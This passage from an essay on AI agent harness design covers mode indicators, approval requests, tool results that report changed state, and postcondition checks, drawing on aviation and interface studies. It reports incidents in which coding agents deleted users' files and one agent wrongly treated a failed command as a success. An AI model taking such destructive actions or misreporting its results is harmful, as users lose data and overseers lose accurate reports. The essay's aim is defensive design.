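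Some designers have therefore tried to show what a mode does instead of giving its name. One design puts a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading affected by a mode change, where pilots already look. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019), 20 participants reported less mental demand with this display than with the traditional one. The researchers also measured pupil size and gaze, and concluded that the border improved awareness, but those measures don't show how many changes a pilot would miss. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw proposes an additional screen that shows in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next.

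An agent's equivalent of a mode indicator is a line in its prompt, such as one that reads "database: development" 300 times before it reads "production" once. The model receives the line every time, so it can't fail to look at it as a pilot can. But it can still fail to act on it, like the nine pilots who looked and did nothing. In the FrozenLake experiment, models moved into holes that a current listing had shown them.

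The pilot studies give some support for writing "reset_db.sh would empty the production database" instead of "environment: prod", because pilots often failed to work out the consequences of the mode they were shown. The studies don't show whether a model becomes less responsive to a line that rarely changes.

Showing the line only when it matters might make it more noticeable, but a missing line could then mean either that all is well or that the display has failed. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short line for each important mode and repeat the relevant one when the agent calls a command that depends on it. The harness would hold the call and show the agent what it would do, and the agent would have to confirm the target by name. A builder could test this by comparing a permanent line, a line shown only with the held command, and both together.

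### What an approval request should show

A person who approves actions often sees less than the agent does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. For the database script, that would be:

```
Allow this command?   bash reset_db.sh
```

The same command can empty either the development database or the production one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files. In their example, an agent builds a project containing a malicious component. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it lets the component read the user's SSH key (a login credential) and change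 their command-line settings.

A better request would look like this:

```
EMPTY THE PRODUCTION DATABASE?

Command        bash reset_db.sh
Target         db-prod-2 / shop   (PRODUCTION)
Your request   "Clear the test data"
Last checked   14:31:40, by the harness
Changed since  Target was DEVELOPMENT when the agent read it at 14:09
the agent's    Branch switched from main to release-3.2 at 14:22
reading
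Undo           Only from last night's backup (02:00)

[ Refuse ]     [ Empty db-prod-2 ]
```

The target and the user's words appear close together, so the conflict between "production" and "test data" is easy to see. The harness should supply these facts, because the agent may hold the same outdated belief that the person is supposed to catch. The owner of DataTalks.Club, for instance, relied on the agent's description and believed it was deleting only duplicates. The line on undoing the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

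Asking for approval also creates a gap between checking the state and acting on it, which lasts as long as the person takes to answer. For example, someone may switch the branch while the request is waiting. The harness should therefore tie the approval to the target as well as the command, check the target again after the person approves, and ask again if it has changed.

For changes to files, the harness can wait to ask for approval until the effects are known. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user can then review what the commands did instead of guessing from their names. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Staging doesn't work for commands that reach a remote database or send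 an email.

### Whether better requests improve decisions

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people catch more outdated facts when an approval request shows the resolved target, the time of the last check and what has changed since. The closest evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested approval requests for actions that broke a user's instructions.

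In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem. As with the database script, the command leaves out the fact that matters.

Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

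| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made better decisions when requests gave more information. From the first row to the last, unsafe approvals fell by more than half, while safe approvals fell only slightly. The benefit of organising the same facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The gain from exact arguments alone could also be due to chance. Even with the best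 request, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

These results probably apply in part to outdated facts. A request marked "PRODUCTION" should be easier to judge than one about the origin of a file, because it takes less reasoning. But half the actions in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to read carefully. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands this week has less reason to, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts.

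Longer requests for every command could make this worse, since people took at least twice as long to answer the two most informative versions as the short description. Longer requests would make more sense for actions that are hard to undo or whose target has changed since the agent read it. Harmless commands could run without a prompt inside a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to the survey of approval prompts.

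A test of requests about outdated facts should copy these conditions. Each participant would handle perhaps 100 requests, and the target would silently change in only two or three of them. One group would see the command alone, another the command with its current target, and a third the target with its recent changes. In some runs, the harness should also show the wrong target, to test whether people trust a detailed request even when it is wrong.

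## Making tools report what happened and what changed

Suppose the billing agent calls `set_delivery("sandbox")` at 10:23, as a precaution before sending the test invoices, and gets back "ok". The reply could mean that the setting changed, or only that the system accepted the request. It also doesn't show that delivery had been set to "live", so the agent doesn't learn that it has just undone a colleague's change. The month's real invoices may now go to the staff log.

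Tools and the harness can give an agent three kinds of feedback:

- a **result**, which reports what the agent's own action did
- a **notice**, which reports a change that the agent did not make
- a **refusal**, which reports that an action did not run and names what the agent should read again

If a tool returns "error" both for a refusal and for a lost connection, the agent can't tell whether a second attempt is safe.

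### What to return instead of "ok"

A better result for the same call would be:

```
DONE           delivery changed on billing-eu (production system)
Old value      live
New value      sandbox (read back at 10:23:41)
Version        18 (was 17)
Also changed   Nothing
```

The first line would show if a command reached the wrong account. The old value would show the colleague's switch, giving the agent a reason to ask before it continues. The harness can save the version number for its next version check. The last line lists side effects. For example, if approving a template also makes the billing system go live, the approval's result should include "delivery: sandbox → live".

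After changing a value, a tool should read the stored value from the system and report it instead of repeating the agent's argument. In the office tests by Gao and colleagues, ServiceNow stored higher costs than the agent had submitted, and a tool that repeated the argument would have hidden the difference.

If the agent had left the setting alone, it could have received a notice after the 10:15 switch, or a refusal when it tried to send:

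```
CHANGED BY SOMEONE ELSE   delivery: sandbox → live
When and by whom          10:15, accounts
Your last reading         10:02, sandbox
Affects                   send_invoices
```

```
REFUSED      send_invoices did not run. No invoices went out.
Reason       This call requires sandbox. Delivery is live.
Read again   delivery (you read version 16; it is now 17)
Next step    Ask the manager. Accounts may need live delivery.
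```

The refusal starts by stating that nothing happened, because the agent would otherwise have to guess whether the command had any effect. If the command stopped partway, the tool should return a result such as "80 of 200 sent". The refusal also includes the next step, because a correct diagnosis may not be enough. In ContractBench, a second attempt with the failure labelled solved only two more of 42 cases than a plain second attempt. Guards against editing a file that has changed since the agent last read it already return the name of the file to read again.

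### Why a check needs the answer "unknown"

An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe four ways in which a reply can mislead an agent or an action can go wrong:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the system receives the request and may carry it out, but the reply never arrives.
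- **Delayed visibility:** the action works, but a read soon afterwards returns the old data.
- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes happen, and the reply may still report success.
- **Conflict:** the action fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent read it.

Their remedy is for the harness to check the postcondition, which is what must be true after the action if it worked. For an invoice entry, the postcondition is

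$$C = (\text{row exists}) \land (\text{invoice number matches}) \land (\text{amount matches})$$

A check that looked only for the row would accept an entry with the wrong amount.

The check can return true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because many systems answer reads from copies that take time to receive a write. Suppose `send_invoices` times out, and in 60% of such timeouts the invoices went out anyway. The billing log shows 70% of completed batches within a second. If the harness looks after one second and finds nothing, the chance that the invoices went out is still

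$$\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.4}\approx 31\%$$

A harness that treated this as "false" and retried would send duplicates almost a third of the time. If it first waited long enough for 99% of completed batches to appear in the log, the chance of a duplicate would fall to about 1.5%.

| What the reading shows | Answer | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| The complete effect | True | Reports success and does not retry |
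| No effect, but the reading may be older than the write | Unknown | Waits and checks again |
| No effect, after enough time for a write to appear | False | Retries |

A "false" result from the check can still be wrong, because a slow request might arrive afterward. The harness should attach an idempotency key, a label shared by every attempt at the same operation. A system that supports these keys carries out the operation at most once, but in other systems the check is the only protection against running it twice.

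If the harness stops waiting before it has an answer, it should return "unknown" to the agent, with a warning not to repeat the action. Mansoor and colleagues' published algorithm returns "failure" in this case, which could lead the model to repeat the call.

### The test of verified tool calls

The researchers tested their method in a simulator, with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected the four faults with these probabilities:

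| Fault level | Timeout | Delayed visibility | Partial success | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The baseline agent had instructions to retry a failed call without checking anything. The verified version checked first and retried only if the action had not happened. Both could retry each operation once. Each version ran 25 times at each fault level on each task, for 300 runs in total:

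| Task and fault level | Success, baseline → verified | Runs with a duplicate action, baseline → verified |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

Duplicates fell in all six comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in four. Success improved significantly only on the customer task with frequent faults.

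A run could count as a success despite containing a duplicate, because the success formula for this task covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages. In the hardest customer setting, 72% of baseline runs contained a duplicate and 64% succeeded, so at least 36% did both. The duplicate rates are therefore the better measure of whether the method works.

A separate experiment on the customer task, with medium faults, compared the parts of the method:

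| Version | Success | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, never retry | About 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | About 72% | About 28% |

Checking evidently helped more than retrying. But a fifth of runs contained a duplicate even when the wrapper around the tools never retried. The most likely source is the model, which may have repeated a call after the wrapper reported a failure. If so, the harness should use the same key for every request for the same invoice batch. The paper's keys depend partly on the time of the call, so a later repeat could get a new key.

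The paper doesn't report how much overhead the checks add. The wrapper checks only after an unclear reply, so the overhead should be small on a reliable system, but each check requires a wait and at least one read. With medium faults, timeouts alone would trigger a check on about one call in five. Someone also has to write a postcondition for each tool, as the researchers did by hand for their two tasks. Because the faults were invented and run in a simulator, the results can't show how many duplicates the method would prevent in a real company.

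### The Gemini CLI file loss

On 21 July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost files belonging to a user, Anuraag Gupta, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). A Hacker News discussion of Gupta's account, reproduced on the website frontpage, quotes parts of the session. Gupta asked the agent to move everything in its current folder into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran a command to create that folder next to the current one, moved the files, and then could not find them.

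The agent wrote that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later moves as successful. If so, the agent mistook a failed command for a success and based every later step on that mistake.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes mainly from the agent's own explanation after the loss. Gupta argues that Windows gave each file the same new name, so each one overwrote the previous one. He wrote his analysis with AI help and admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands involved. One reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name. Another pointed out that no file with that name appeared in the output. The discussion doesn't settle where the files went.

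The agent had tried to create the new folder outside the project folder, and it also wrote that security restrictions kept it from searching there. It therefore couldn't have used its ordinary tools to confirm that the new folder existed. A postcondition check with the same restrictions would have returned "unknown", and the harness could have blocked the moves until someone confirmed the destination.

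Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, the company's coding agent. The deletions happened most often when Codex had full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that names the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A delete tool that returned the full path and the number of files before deleting anything would give the harness a chance to stop the deletion.

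### Sounds, pedals and vibrations

Psychologists have tested several ways to make modes harder to overlook. In a 1986 experiment by Monk, each keystroke made a sound that depended on the current mode, which cut mode errors by a third. Monk considered sound a good choice because people don't constantly look at the screen as they work.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, compared a visual signal of the current mode with a physical one. They recruited 12 experts and 12 beginners in vi, a text editor in which the same keys either type letters or move the cursor, depending on the mode. Participants had to insert text after each of 75 capitalised words while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds. Each person worked under four conditions, switching modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while typing, with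 a screen that either turned dark pink in typing mode or stayed white.

Both signals significantly reduced mode errors. The switching method explained 11–16% of the variation in errors and the screen colour 4–5%. Only the pedal helped people resume work faster after an interruption, and adding the colour to the pedal had no further benefit for the experts.

A second experiment with 15 experts tested whether the benefit came from using a foot or from holding the pedal down. One pedal kept typing mode on only while the person held it down, and the other switched modes with each press. The experts made fewer errors with the held pedal than with the keys or the switching pedal. The switching pedal was no better than the keys by the stricter of two ways of counting errors.

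Touch can also draw attention to changes that the operator didn't request. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested this on pilots in a flight simulator. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the participants were 21 flight instructors in three equal groups:

| Signal for a change in the automation | Changes noticed |
|---|---|
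| Visual display only | 83% |
| Vibration on the wrist only | Nearly all |
| Vibration and visual display | Nearly all |

A device vibrated on the inner or outer side of a pilot's wrist to indicate which of two changes had occurred. Pilots with the device usually responded about a second sooner, and for one kind of event they took about two seconds instead of five. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that pilots misread only seven of 168 changes and that the signals did not affect their other tasks. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when that arm was busy.

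A vibration helps a pilot whose eyes are busy because it reaches a different sense, but a text-reading model receives the notice and everything else as one stream of text. The pilot study therefore doesn't show whether making a notice more prominent, such as by writing it in capitals, would help a model. The typing study doesn't show this either, because muscle tension may have reminded the typists of their mode, and a model has no muscles.

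In Monk's design, the sound played with the keystroke, so the user might already have made an error by the time they heard it. A tool result that reads "200 sent, delivery: live" has the same weakness, because the agent sees that delivery is live only after the messages have been sent.

With the held pedal, the mode lasted only as long as the person needed it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to name the mode in each call, as in `send_invoices(mode="test")`, so that the mode doesn't stay on after the call. We can't tell from the pedal experiment how much this would help a model.

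The vi experts often pressed Escape to make sure they were in cursor mode, which did no harm if they already were. They couldn't do this with the switching pedal, because an extra press would have put them in the wrong mode. For the same reason, tools should offer `set_delivery("sandbox")`, which gives the same setting however often the agent calls it, instead of `toggle_delivery()`.

### Which changes should interrupt the agent

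If a harness announces every change, most of the notices won't matter to the agent's task. Suppose a company has 300 settings that each change once a day, and each notice takes 40 tokens. The notices would add 12,000 tokens a day, which many models can fit in their context. The greater risk is that an agent working on a delivery will ignore the one notice about delivery among 299 others.

Aviation has a similar problem with alarms. Spencer (2000), in *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, cites an observation of 184 airline crews in which 85% of errors had no consequences, so an alarm for every error would usually be a distraction. An alarm also doesn't guarantee that the crew will catch the errors that matter. Spencer also cites a NASA analysis of 500 incident reports, in which the altitude alarm prompted only 10% of crews' recoveries from altitude errors in highly automated aircraft.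 This probably understates the alarm's value, because pilots who responded to it early may have had nothing to report.

Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane that compared ways of handling interruptions. People responded promptly to immediate interruptions but made more errors in the task they had left. When they could choose when to respond, they worked more accurately on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. Sarter would reserve alarms for events that justify an immediate shift of attention in almost any circumstances.

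For an agent, the dividing line can be whether the change makes a premise of an action false:

| What the change affects | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| A premise of the action the agent is trying to run | Refuse the action and name what to read again |
| A premise of an action the agent has planned | Add a notice to the next tool result |
| Something the agent has read, but no planned action | Update the state display |
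| Nothing the agent has read or plans to use | Record the change in the log only |

The first row has the best support. In the file experiment by Liu and colleagues, having to view the change before answering helped all three models at least twice as much as an alert alone. A refusal also prevents the wrong action even if the model ignores the message. The alert alone still helped, which gives some support for notices.

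The case for leaving out irrelevant notices is weaker. In Nakayashiki's experiment, adding a date to every inherited note did not help agents find the outdated warning. In LiveGeo, unrelated events slightly lowered success, but agents had to discover those events themselves. Neither study varied the number of notices. A builder could test this by putting 0, 10 or 100 irrelevant notices before the one about delivery and counting the wrong sends.

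The harness can apply the first row without knowing the agent's plans, because it receives each tool call before running it. The second row is harder because the harness has to predict what the agent will do next. It could use the task's list of expected commands or, if there is no list, wait for the call itself. Before sending a notice, it should combine repeated changes to the same fact. If delivery switches five times between two model calls, the agent needs one notice with the current value and the value it last read.
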